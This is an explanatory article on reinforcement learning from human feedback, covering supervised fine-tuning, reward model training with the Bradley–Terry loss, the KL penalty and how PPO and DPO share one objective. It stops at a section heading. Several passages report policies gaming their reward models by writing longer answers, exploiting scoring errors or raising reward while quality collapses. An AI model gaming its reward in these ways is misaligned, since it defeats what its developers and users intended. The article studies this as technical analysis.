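# Proximal policy optimisation in RLHF and how it differs from DPO

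## What RLHF is and the ideas it rests on

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. It comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a large part of the internet. In the classic version, developers first train the pretrained model to copy example answers. They then collect comparisons between answers and train a second network to turn those comparisons into a score. Finally, they use the score as the reward in reinforcement learning, where the model produces answers and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The best-known early systems used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for this last step, an algorithm that limits how much each update can change the model.

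Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed direct preference optimisation (DPO) as a simpler alternative to PPO in *Direct Preference Optimization*. DPO starts from the same mathematical objective but fits the language model directly to the preference comparisons, without a separate scoring network or the generation of new answers during training. The main point of dispute is whether DPO and PPO produce the same model.

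### Why copying text is not enough

A pretrained model continues text with what is likely to come next, which is not always useful. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a model that may follow "What is the capital of France?" with "What is the capital of Germany?", as if writing a quiz. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, calls the pretraining objective "misaligned" because predicting the next token on a webpage is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

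The obvious fix is to show the model good answers and train it to copy them. This helps a great deal, and RLHF keeps it as a first stage. But *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) describes several problems with copying in the case of summaries. The training loss measures only how closely the model reproduces the demonstration, so it does not distinguish an invented fact from a harmless synonym. It also trains the model to give probability to every demonstration, including the poor ones. Finally, the model continues human-written text during training but its own text in use, so an early mistake can lead to text unlike anything in the demonstrations.

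Rafailov and colleagues give another example of a problem that better imitation would not fix. Suppose half of all people believe some misconception. A model that imitated them perfectly would assert it half the time. Developers want a model that has learned about the misconception but does not assert it, so someone has to specify which of the model's possible outputs are good.

Choosing the better of two answers is also less work than writing one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train systems on tasks that people can judge but not demonstrate. Few people could steer a simulated one-legged robot through a backflip, but almost anyone can watch two clips of a second or two and pick the one that looks more like a backflip. About 900 such choices, made in less than an hour, were enough to train the robot to flip, land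 upright and repeat.

RLHF usually asks people to compare outputs rather than score them, although scores would carry more information. Christiano and colleagues found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, had the same trouble with numerical ratings of text, and found on synthetic tasks that comparisons were almost as useful as the numbers. Both groups reported this trouble only in passing, and neither paper includes a controlled study of labellers. Christiano and colleagues did run one proper test, with a program in place of the human. Learning from comparisons worked much better than learning from exact scores on simulated robots, but neither was consistently better on Atari games. The program's scores were perfectly consistent, so human inconsistency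 cannot explain the robot result. Christiano and colleagues guessed that rewards on widely varying scales are hard to fit. The preference for comparisons therefore has a sound rationale, but this evidence for it is weaker than its wide adoption might suggest.

### The language model as a policy

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, a sampling procedure picks one, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens gives the probability of the whole answer y:

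π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) × π(y₂|x, y₁) × π(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) × …

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. In RLHF, the actions are tokens, and the policy π is the language model being trained.

The arithmetic of RLHF is easier to follow with one prompt and three possible answers, although a real model can give a vast number. Suppose answer A is correct and clear, B is correct but rambling, and C is wrong. The reference probabilities below are the model's probabilities before reinforcement learning, and the true score is how good people find each answer. In practice, nobody observes the true score directly, and people's choices are only noisy evidence of it.

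| Answer | Reference probability | Log-probability | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | −1.609 | 2 |
| B | 0.5 | −0.693 | 1 |
| C | 0.3 | −1.204 | 0 |

The model gives the best answer least often. Its average score is 0.2 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.9, and training is meant to raise this average.

The third column holds natural logarithms. The probability of a long answer is the product of hundreds of token probabilities below one, which soon becomes too small to handle, while its logarithm is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. If A consists of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5, their product is 0.2, and their logarithms, −0.693, −0.223 and −0.693, add up to −1.609. A log-probability is never above zero, and a value closer to zero means a more probable answer.

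RLHF usually turns scores into choice probabilities with the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. It gives 0.5 at zero, 0.73 at 1, 0.88 at 2 and 0.27 at −1. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the probability of a person preferring one answer to another is σ of the difference between the two answers' scores. In the example, people would choose A over B 73% of the time, B over C 73% and A over C 88%. Each comparison records only which answer won, but the win rate over many comparisons can show how much better that answer is. A 73% win rate implies a gap of 1, and an 88% rate a gap of 2. Comparisons can't determine the overall level of the scores, because adding ten to all three would change none of these percentages.

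The last tool is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y|x) log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)], summed over all answers y

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. If training moves the probabilities of A, B and C from 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the average score rises from 0.9 to 1.4, and the divergence is 0.5 log 2.5 + 0.4 log 0.8 + 0.1 log 0.333, or about 0.26. A policy that always answered A would reach the maximum score of 2, at a divergence of log 5, or about 1.61. The first 0.5 increase in score therefore adds about 0.26 to the divergence, while the remaining 0.6 adds about 1.35, roughly five times as much. RLHF multiplies the divergence by a coefficient, β, and subtracts the result from the reward.

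### The pipeline and its first stage

InstructGPT is the standard example of the full pipeline. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and OpenAI trained its pretrained model GPT-3 to imitate them, a stage called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Labellers then ranked several answers from OpenAI's models for each of about 33,000 prompts. A reward model learned from these rankings to score the preferred answers higher. It is a language model with its output layer replaced so that it gives a single number, r(x,y). In the last stage, the policy answered about 31,000 further prompts, which had no human labels. The reward model scored each answer, and PPO adjusted the policy to increase the score minus the KL penalty. Developers can repeat the cycle by collecting new comparisons of the improved policy's answers.

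SFT needs no new mathematics. It uses the same loss as pretraining, the negative log-probability of the text, on different data:

L_SFT = −log π(y|x) = −Σ log π(yₜ | x, earlier tokens), summed over the tokens of the demonstration

Developers normally leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum, so that the model learns to answer questions rather than write them. If a contractor's demonstration is answer A, the loss starts at 1.609. Increasing the probability of A's first token from 0.5 to 0.8 raises the probability of the whole answer to 0.32 and lowers the loss to 1.139.

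The three-answer example also shows the weakness of imitation. The average score rises to 1.14 if the extra 0.12 of probability comes entirely from the wrong answer C, but only to 1.02 if it comes from the acceptable answer B. The SFT loss is 1.139 in both cases, because a demonstration shows one good answer and not how the other answers rank.

InstructGPT's SFT data contained 12,725 training prompts, 11,295 written by labellers and 1,430 by customers. Customers of the original GPT-3 seldom phrased requests as instructions, because the model did not reliably follow them, so OpenAI asked labellers to invent tasks. Labellers made up some tasks freely, based others on uses that customers had described when applying for access, and wrote others as an instruction with several worked examples, which the team could recombine into several training items. The demonstrations were mostly short, and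 half of those for labeller-written prompts had 18 tokens or fewer.

Ouyang and colleagues trained on this material for 16 epochs, or passes through the data. After the first pass the models were already overfitting, as measured by their loss on held-out demonstrations. Further passes still improved both the scores the reward model gave their responses and people's ratings, so even in the imitation stage, better predictions of demonstrations did not mean higher ratings. The team chose its final SFT models by reward score.

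The SFT model has two uses. Reinforcement learning starts from it, because training can only strengthen answers that the policy actually produces, and a model that replies to questions with more questions produces few worth strengthening. A frozen copy also serves as the reference policy π_ref, and the KL penalty measures how far the trained policy has moved from it. The reward model learned mostly from SFT models' answers, so its scores deserve most trust on similar answers. Stiennon and colleagues give this reason for the penalty, and add that the penalty also discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single type of answer.

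InstructGPT used a model from a separate SFT run as both the starting point and the reference policy for PPO. That run lasted 2 epochs instead of 16 and mixed in 10% pretraining text, so the reference policy is similar to the SFT baseline in the published comparisons but is not the same network.

The supervised fine-tuning (SFT) stage has since grown. According to Lambert, the SFT set for Tülu 3, an open training recipe that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2024, has about a million examples, most of them written by other language models. Preference training is now one step in a longer process, and is often followed by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

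### From simulated robots to InstructGPT and DPO

Christiano and colleagues trained agents for simulated robots and Atari games without access to the games' own scores, using reinforcement learning algorithms older than PPO. With 700 human comparisons, their robots nearly matched agents trained on the true reward, while the Atari results were more mixed. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues combined the now familiar parts on text, using a reward model, a KL penalty and PPO to tune a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). For continuing a passage in a given style, 5,000 comparisons were enough for people to prefer the tuned model to the original 86% of the time. Summarisation went less well, and after 60,000 comparisons the models mostly copied whole sentences from the source, possibly because some labellers used copying as a quick test of accuracy.

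Stiennon and colleagues returned to summarisation a year later with larger models and closer supervision of labellers. People preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times its size that was trained only to imitate human-written summaries. The RLHF models wrote longer summaries, which explains part of such gains. At 6.7 billion parameters, length accounted for about a third of the gap between the two kinds of training.

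In 2022, InstructGPT extended the method from one task to whatever customers asked for. In its best-known result, labellers preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labellers preferred InstructGPT 85 ± 3% of the time, and 71 ± 4% of the time when GPT-3 was given a prompt designed to make it follow instructions. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluation probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, because the prompts came from users of earlier InstructGPT models. But they found similar results on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, and with labellers who had produced no training data.

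InstructGPT won 73.4 ± 2% of the time against the SFT baseline, which had already learned from demonstrations. This is a better measure of what the comparisons and PPO contributed than the better-known 85% figure, which also includes the gains from imitation. Training the largest PPO model took 60 petaflop/s-days, against 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3.

That figure excludes the engineering effort of running several large networks together and sampling from one of them throughout training. DPO, introduced in May 2023, was designed to avoid that effort. Rafailov and colleagues tested it on models of up to 6 billion parameters and reported that it matched or outperformed PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue. Lambert recalls that influential models trained with DPO appeared only that autumn, once developers had found that it needed a lower learning rate.

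## Collecting preferences and training the reward model

PPO and DPO both depend on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt and two answers, one of which a labeller judged better. In the classic pipeline, a reward model fitted to these pairs scores whatever the policy produces, including answers no person has seen. PPO then trains the policy to raise that score, even where the score is wrong, so the comparisons and the reward model limit how good the final policy can be.

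### Where the comparisons come from

Ouyang and colleagues took most of InstructGPT's prompts from customers trying out earlier versions of the model, with at most 200 from any one customer. Nearly half of the prompts asked for a piece of writing, such as a story, and about an eighth were open questions. Most of the answers came from SFT models, and a few came from policies already trained with PPO.

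The reward model will later have to score the policy's own output, so it matters which model wrote the answers being compared. Answers are on-policy if they come from the current policy, and off-policy if they come from another model or an earlier version. Lambert notes that people who collect preferences use "on-policy" more loosely, for answers from the current family of models. Models differ in how they tend to answer, so comparisons of answers from a closely related model are more useful than comparisons of answers from an unrelated one.

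The choice of pairs also affects how much useful information each label provides. In the three-answer example, two independent draws from the reference policy give the same answer 38% of the time, and only 12% of pairs compare A with C. A real model seldom repeats a long answer word for word, but it often produces two that are nearly the same. *PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) showed that when both answers are sampled from the current policy, the training signal from the comparisons doesn't quite point in the direction that would most improve the true objective. Its method mixes ordinary pairs with more contrasting ones, in which one answer comes from a version of the policy pushed further from the reference policy and the other from a version pulled back towards it. On a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, this cut labelling and computing costs by over 40% in iterative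 DPO. The experiment used an existing reward model instead of human labellers, so the saving with real people may differ.

InstructGPT's labellers were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. OpenAI selected them by testing how well they recognised sensitive content and how often they agreed with its researchers. It told them to put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data, even if a request was potentially harmful, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The reward model therefore learned this group's judgements under the training instructions.

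The labellers agreed with one another 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time. A second group, who took no screening test and produced no training data, agreed 77.3 ± 1.3% of the time, so the screening did not produce higher agreement. In Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation project, the researchers agreed with one another 73 ± 4% of the time.

Many projects ask labellers how strongly they prefer an answer. According to Lambert, Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale of preference between two answers, but reduced each rating to a win or loss for training. He estimates that a serious collection effort costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, and says that as of 2026 no open model has come with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Many teams use judgements from AI models instead of human ones. For some tasks a program can build the preference pairs, for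 example by pairing a correct solution to a mathematics problem with an incorrect one.

### From rankings to pairs

To get more comparisons from each prompt, Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to rank between four and nine answers. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four answers give 6 pairs and nine give 36. In the three-answer example, the ranking A, B, C gives the pairs A over B, A over C and B over C.

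These pairs overlap heavily, since each of nine answers appears in eight pairs. When the team shuffled all the pairs into one large dataset, the same answer could contribute to eight separate updates, and the reward model overfitted within a single pass through the data. The team solved this by treating all the pairs from one prompt as a single batch element, so that they contribute to the same update. The model scores each of the nine answers once, and the loss uses those scores for all 36 comparisons. Dividing the loss by the number of pairs stops long rankings from counting for more than short ones. Batching by prompt saved computation and made the reward model more accurate on comparisons held out of training.

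### A language model that outputs one number

The reward model starts as a copy of the SFT model, with a new final layer that outputs a single score instead of one for each token in the vocabulary. InstructGPT used a reward model with 6 billion parameters for policies of every size, because training one with 175 billion could be unstable.

The new layer could produce a number at every token of the answer, but only the number at the end-of-text token is used as the score, because the network has not processed the whole answer until then. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, rebuilt OpenAI's summarisation pipeline and printed the numbers at the other positions too. For one summary, they began at −4.87 and stayed negative almost to the end, while the valid score at the last token was 0.65. The loss is never applied to the earlier numbers,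 so they aren't valid scores. For the same reason, an answer that ends without an end-of-text token has no valid score, and Huang and colleagues gave such answers a fixed reward of −1.

### The Bradley–Terry loss

The Bradley–Terry model sets the probability that a labeller prefers y_w to y_l at

P(y_w preferred to y_l) = e^(r(x,y_w)) / [e^(r(x,y_w)) + e^(r(x,y_l))]

Dividing the top and bottom by e^(r(x,y_w)) leaves 1/(1 + e^(−(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)))), which is the familiar σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)). Training looks for the scores that make the labellers' recorded choices as probable as possible. The probability of all the choices together is a product with one factor per comparison. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns the maximisation into a minimisation. The loss for one pair is then

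L_RM = −log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l))

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. If the reward model has learned the true scores in the three-answer example, its predictions and losses are as follows.

| Pair | Score gap | Probability that the first wins | Loss if the first wins | Loss if the second wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
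| A and B | 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 1.313 |
| B and C | 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 1.313 |
| A and C | 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 2.127 |

The gradient, which gives the direction and size of each update, is

∇L_RM = −σ(r(x,y_l) − r(x,y_w)) × [∇r(x,y_w) − ∇r(x,y_l)]

A training step moves against the gradient, so it raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's. The factor at the front of the gradient is the probability that the reward model had given to the opposite result. It is 0.5 for a new model that scores every answer equally. Once the model has learned the true scores, the factor is 0.119 when A is chosen over C and 0.881 when C is chosen over A, which is rarer. In 1,000 comparisons of A and C, about 881 small updates that widen the gap between their scores balance about 119 large updates that narrow it, so the gap stays at 2. Inconsistent choices are therefore not a problem in themselves, because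 their rate determines how large a gap the model learns.

This balance needs many comparisons of the same or similar answers, but because of cost, a single contractor labelled most of InstructGPT's comparisons. When a pair has only one label, its loss keeps falling as the gap widens, from 0.127 at a gap of 2 to 0.007 at a gap of 5, and nothing in that pair stops the gap from growing. Developers usually make only one pass through the data to prevent this memorisation. However, when Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models under many settings for *RewardBench 2*, eight of the best eighteen had made two passes.

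### Why only score differences count

Labellers only compare answers to the same prompt, so their comparisons don't determine the overall level of the scores, which can differ from one prompt to the next. If an answer to one prompt scores 3 and an answer to another scores 1, that is no evidence that the first answer is better. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a guide to fast decision-making models, similarly explains that a single score has no probabilistic meaning, although the gap between two scores predicts a choice.

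Developers set the overall level of the reward model's scores by convention. Ouyang and colleagues added a constant to every score so that the labellers' demonstrations averaged zero. If three answers scored 2, 1 and 0, and the first were the only demonstration, their scores would become 0, −1 and −2. This gives PPO a sensible starting range, and a score of zero means roughly "as good as a typical demonstration". One constant can't remove the differences in level between prompts, but these differences don't affect which of a prompt's answers scores highest.

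### How accurate the early reward models were

A reward model's accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which it scores the labeller's preferred answer higher. To test whether InstructGPT's reward models had learned only the tastes of particular labellers, Ouyang and colleagues divided the labellers into five groups. They trained on four groups, tested on the fifth, and repeated this until each group had been left out. Accuracy was 72.4 ± 0.4% for labellers in the training groups and 69.6 ± 0.9% for those left out.

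Disagreement among people limits how high these figures can go, and the limit depends on how the disagreement is spread over the pairs. Suppose every pair splits labellers 84 to 16. Two random labellers then agree about 73% of the time, as InstructGPT's did, and a model that always picked the majority's choice would be right 84% of the time. Suppose instead that labellers are unanimous on 45% of pairs and evenly split on the rest. They still agree about 73% of the time, but no model could be right more than about 73% of the time. InstructGPT's 72.4% may therefore have been close to the limit or as much as 11 points below it, and the agreement rate alone is not enough to tell which.

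Huang and colleagues measured how reward model accuracy grows with size on OpenAI's summary comparisons. Averaged over four training runs each, accuracy was 62.8% for a model with 1 billion parameters, 66.9% at 2.8 billion and 68.9% at 6.9 billion. The test was fairly hard because its summary pairs came from 241 combinations of models, while the training pairs came from 47. Accuracy also varied widely between batches of labels. The smallest model scored 50.8% on one batch, which is close to chance, and 77.1% on another.

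The labellers had also recorded their confidence on a scale from 1 to 9. The largest model was right 76.5% of the time at confidence 9 and 58.1% at confidence 6, but 79.5% at confidence 1, which puzzled Huang and colleagues. A likely explanation is that the scale ran from certainty that one summary was better to certainty that the other was. Consistent with this, the results contain no rating of 5, and accuracy is lowest around the middle.

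Unlike accuracy, calibration takes into account the size of the score gap between two responses. A well-calibrated reward model is right 73% of the time on pairs with a gap of 1, and 88% of the time on pairs with a gap of 2. Huang and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the gap, but less reliably than the Bradley–Terry model predicts, probably because the test pairs were so varied.

### Reward models and their tests since 2025

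The Bradley–Terry model still dominates practice, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*. The main alternative is the generative reward model, a language model that writes an assessment of the answers before giving a verdict. Some generative models use a rubric, a list of explicit criteria that may be specific to the prompt. *Beyond Length Scaling* (2026) describes a move towards increasingly long assessments, encouraged by the success of long reasoning in language models. There are also hybrids, such as the one in *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026), where one network writes the reasoning and a second reads it and outputs a number for each answer. The training loss reduces to Bradley–Terry when there are two answers.

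A generative reward model can give reasons for its judgements, which a scalar model can't, but reinforcement learning still needs a number for every answer. Generative models often rank answers more reliably than they score them out of ten, so *RRC* (2026) constructs the reward from the model's ranking of several answers.

Tests of reward models have also become harder. Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 from 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real users. The prompts cover factual accuracy, mathematics, safety, precise instructions (such as "Answer without the letter u"), staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers. For most prompts, the reward model must give its highest score to the one correct answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%, compared with 50% when there are two answers. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on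 the original RewardBench. In their results, Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar model with 8 billion parameters, scored highest at 84.1%, ahead of Google's general-purpose model Gemini 2.5 Pro at 79.5%, but it scored only 66.3% on precise instructions.

A reward model's performance depends heavily on the model it is trained from. Malik and colleagues found that their reward models based on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which was already strong at mathematics, beat their 70-billion-parameter Llama-based ones on the mathematics questions, whatever preference data they used.

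### Why an accurate reward model can be a poor teacher

A benchmark score is useful if it predicts how good a policy the reward model will produce. Malik and colleagues tested this with best-of-N sampling and PPO. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers and the reward model picks one, with no further training. Across 113 reward models, with 16 answers per prompt, benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers. In PPO runs with 17 reward models, the weakest produced worse policies, but those scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 produced similar ones. Some of the highest scorers did badly because they came from a different line of models than the policy or were trained on different prompts.

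Other papers have also found that a reward model's benchmark score is only weakly linked to the results of RLHF. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that among the top reward models of the time, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after RLHF. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compared reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters on the same policy. The largest produced the best policy, but a higher RewardBench score did not always help. The policy trained with the smallest tended to raise its reward by writing longer answers.

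Best-of-N sampling uses only the order of the scores, whereas PPO also uses their size. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, worked out the consequences. The property they identified is reward variance, which measures how widely the scores spread over the answers that the policy is likely to give:

Var(r) = Σ π(y|x) [r(x,y) − average score]², summed over all answers y

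In the three-answer example, the true scores have an average of 0.9 under the reference probabilities and a variance of 0.2 × 1.1² + 0.5 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.49. A second reward model might score A, B and C at 1.1, 1.0 and 0.9. It also ranks the answers perfectly, but its variance is 0.0049, a hundredth as large. The policy gets almost the same reward whatever it answers, so it has little to learn from.

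Multiplying all the scores by ten would fix this particular model, and Razin and colleagues put their reward models on a common scale to rule out differences in scale as the cause. The problem can remain after rescaling, because a reward model might use most of its range to separate gibberish, which the policy almost never writes, from everything else, leaving the scores for A, B and C close together at the top.

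Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the reward variance raised to the power −1/3. A hundredfold drop in variance therefore makes this minimum time about 4.6 times longer. They also proved, for a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every answer, that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be slower, by any factor, than training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. This second result is a deliberately extreme case. It requires the inaccurate model to give a very high score to one good answer, and it covers only how fast the policy first improves.

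Their experiments tested less extreme cases. An existing reward model served as the true reward, so the team could measure real improvement without people. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of pairs of the policy's own answers and pairs of other models' answers from an existing dataset. They made a sixth by compressing the true reward's values while keeping their order. The table shows four of the six and the true reward.

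| Source of the reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's own pairs for all prompts | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Policy's own pairs for half the prompts | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Existing dataset only | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

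A policy with 2.8 billion parameters improved much more slowly with the compressed reward than with the less accurate reward models. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, one of the learned reward models worked better than the true reward. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on the dataset's answers. The negative correlation is partly due to the artificial sixth model and should not be taken as a general rule. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94.

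High variance does not make up for inaccuracy in a reward model. In a further test with publicly available reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score but not in the true reward. An inaccurate model can also lose its early advantage with longer training, as the policy begins to exploit the model's errors. Razin and colleagues used RLOO, a relative of PPO that needs less compute, so their results demonstrate the mechanism but don't measure how well PPO would have done.

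In a later paper, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, the same group (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) showed that some wrong scores are harmless, because the policy hardly ever gives the answer or because the score is below the policy's average anyway. A few wrong scores help. In their simplest setting, the upward pressure on an answer equals its probability times the amount by which its score exceeds the average. Suppose the policy gives the excellent answer A only 1% of the time, the acceptable B 50% and the wrong C 49%. With the true scores, the average is 0.52, so the pressure is 0.015 on A and 0.24 on B. The policy moves towards B first and can stay there for a long time. If the reward model wrongly scored B at zero, the pressure would be 0.020 on A and slightly negative on B, and the policy would move directly towards A.

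Shang and colleagues used this to adjust the accuracy measure so that it does not count a wrong ranking when the worse answers score below the policy's average. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each. The adjusted measure usually predicted the results better than plain accuracy, but its correlation with them stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. No quick test yet identifies the best reward model for a given policy in advance.

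Generative reward models have a similar problem. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two of them, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracy differed by less than one point on each of three benchmarks. A policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while one trained with RRM-32B got steadily higher rewards and then collapsed in quality. Lai and colleagues traced this to correct verdicts with bad reasons. In their example, a user describes a failed presentation, and the judge rightly picks the sympathetic reply but gives its bullet points as the reason. A policy trained on such verdicts can learn to write bullet points. On one benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had unsound reasons, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's. Google's Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference reasons and judged whether the two models' reasons matched them, so the exact percentages depend on its judgement,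 but the gap between the models was large on all three benchmarks.

### Can one score stand for many people?

The most basic objection to the reward model is that a single score cannot distinguish disagreement between people from indifference. Ouyang and colleagues concede that no one can train a system that fits everyone's preferences at once. Suppose 60% of people always want a short answer to some question and 40% always want a long one. The Bradley–Terry loss gives the short answer a lead of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. It would give the same lead if everyone were nearly indifferent and chose the short answer 60% of the time, even though few people would then mind getting the short answer. Most of InstructGPT's pairs had only one label each, so the data could not show which case applied. Ouyang and colleagues add that the average preference may be the wrong target, for instance when a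 text mainly affects a minority group whose members should perhaps have more say.

Some patterns of choice fit no set of scores. Suppose three labellers rank the answers A, B, C, then B, C, A, and then C, A, B. Each labeller is consistent, but two out of three prefer A to B, two out of three prefer B to C, and two out of three prefer C to A. No scores can put A above B, B above C and C above A, so the Bradley–Terry model's best fit scores all three equally and predicts 50% for every pair, where the real figure is 67%. The model is restrictive even without a cycle. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, it has to predict that A beats C 88% of the time.

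Lambert lists reasons to expect such trouble in practice. People's preferences drift, even during a long labelling session, and depend on how an interface presents the choices. It is harder to say how often this produces real cycles. InstructGPT's rankings can't be used to measure this, because labellers who put answers in order can't record a cycle.

*From Approximation to Emergence* treats the reward model as a local approximation that summarises whatever the labellers responded to in the answers they saw. Such an approximation does not settle whether human values can be reduced to one number. This is a fair defence of the statistics, but it is less reassuring once PPO optimises the reward model's score and the policy begins to produce answers unlike those the labellers saw.

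There is also some evidence that the approximation loses little. In InstructGPT's test, the reward model's accuracy fell by less than three percentage points on labellers whose choices it had never seen, so most of what it learned was common to the labellers. But because all the labellers came from the same small pool, followed the same instructions and had passed the same screening, the result cannot show how well the scores would suit people with quite different views.

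A more ambitious response is to give up the single score. Ouyang and colleagues suggest models that developers could condition on the preferences of particular groups, though someone would still have to decide which groups count. More recently, *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can predict an individual user's preferences. Its results track the quality of the resulting policies more closely than other benchmarks do, under both best-of-N sampling and PPO. Modelling groups or individuals separately accounts for disagreement between people, but not for cycles in one person's choices. A generative model that reads both answers together could represent those cycles, because its verdicts don't have to form a consistent order. However, the cycles are lost when developers convert the verdicts into one reward per answer for PPO. DPO has the same limitation because it also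 relies on the Bradley–Terry loss.

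## The objective that PPO and DPO both start from

A reward model can score any answer, but training also needs a rule for how much a higher score is worth if the policy has to change a great deal to get it. The standard rule, for a prompt x, is to find the policy π that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

J(π) = Σ π(y|x) r(x,y) − β KL(π‖π_ref), summed over all answers y

The first term is the average reward of the policy's answers. The second is a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the reference policy. Training averages J over many prompts.

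With β = 1 and the true scores from the three-answer example, the reference policy has an average score of 0.9 and a divergence of 0, so J is 0.9. The policy that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 has an average of 1.4 and a divergence of 0.26, so J is 1.14. A policy that always answers A has an average of 2 but a divergence of 1.61, so J is 0.39, which is lower than if the reference policy had been left unchanged.

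Without the KL penalty, always answering A would be the best policy. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that this would hold even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. They see it as a flaw in plain reward maximisation because a language model should be able to give a range of answers, though they concede that in translation or summarisation a user may only want the best one. The case for the penalty is stronger when the scores come from a reward model, because the model may have misjudged the answer it scores highest.

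In early experiments the KL term also helped to define the task. Ziegler and colleagues asked labellers to judge only the style of a continuation, and relied on the KL term to keep the text coherent and on topic. They add that the term also rewards entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its probability. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) writes this as −KL(π‖π_ref) = H(π) + Σ π(y|x) log π_ref(y|x), where H(π) is the entropy. The sum favours answers that already had a high probability under the reference policy.

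### Which way the divergence runs

The KL divergence between two distributions depends on which comes first. RLHF uses the reverse KL, KL(π‖π_ref), which averages over the trained policy's answers. The forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), averages over the reference policy's answers. The table compares the two for two changes to the reference policy in the three-answer example, with the remaining probabilities scaled in proportion.

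| Change | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| Give 10% to a new answer whose reference probability was one in a million | 1.06 | 0.11 |
| Cut the wrong answer C from 0.3 to 0.001 | 0.35 | 1.46 |

The reverse KL heavily penalises text that the reference policy would almost never write, which is where the reward model's scores are least reliable. It penalises dropping a bad answer much less. The forward KL does the opposite, so it would heavily penalise dropping bad answers, which is one of the changes that training is supposed to make.

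The reverse KL also has a practical advantage: it and the reward term are both averages over the policy's own answers, so the same samples serve for both. It also leads to a simple exact solution. For a forward KL penalty, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) derives the solution β π_ref(y|x)/(Λ − r(x,y)), where Λ has to be found by trial for each prompt. In the example with β = 1, Λ is about 2.39, and the best policy under the forward KL penalty gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.51, 0.36 and 0.13.

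Few direct comparisons of the two penalties exist. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) tested both on mathematics with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the reverse KL worked better. The paper attributes this to the forward KL keeping the policy's answers more varied than is useful for mathematics, which might not be a disadvantage in other tasks.

### Deriving the best policy

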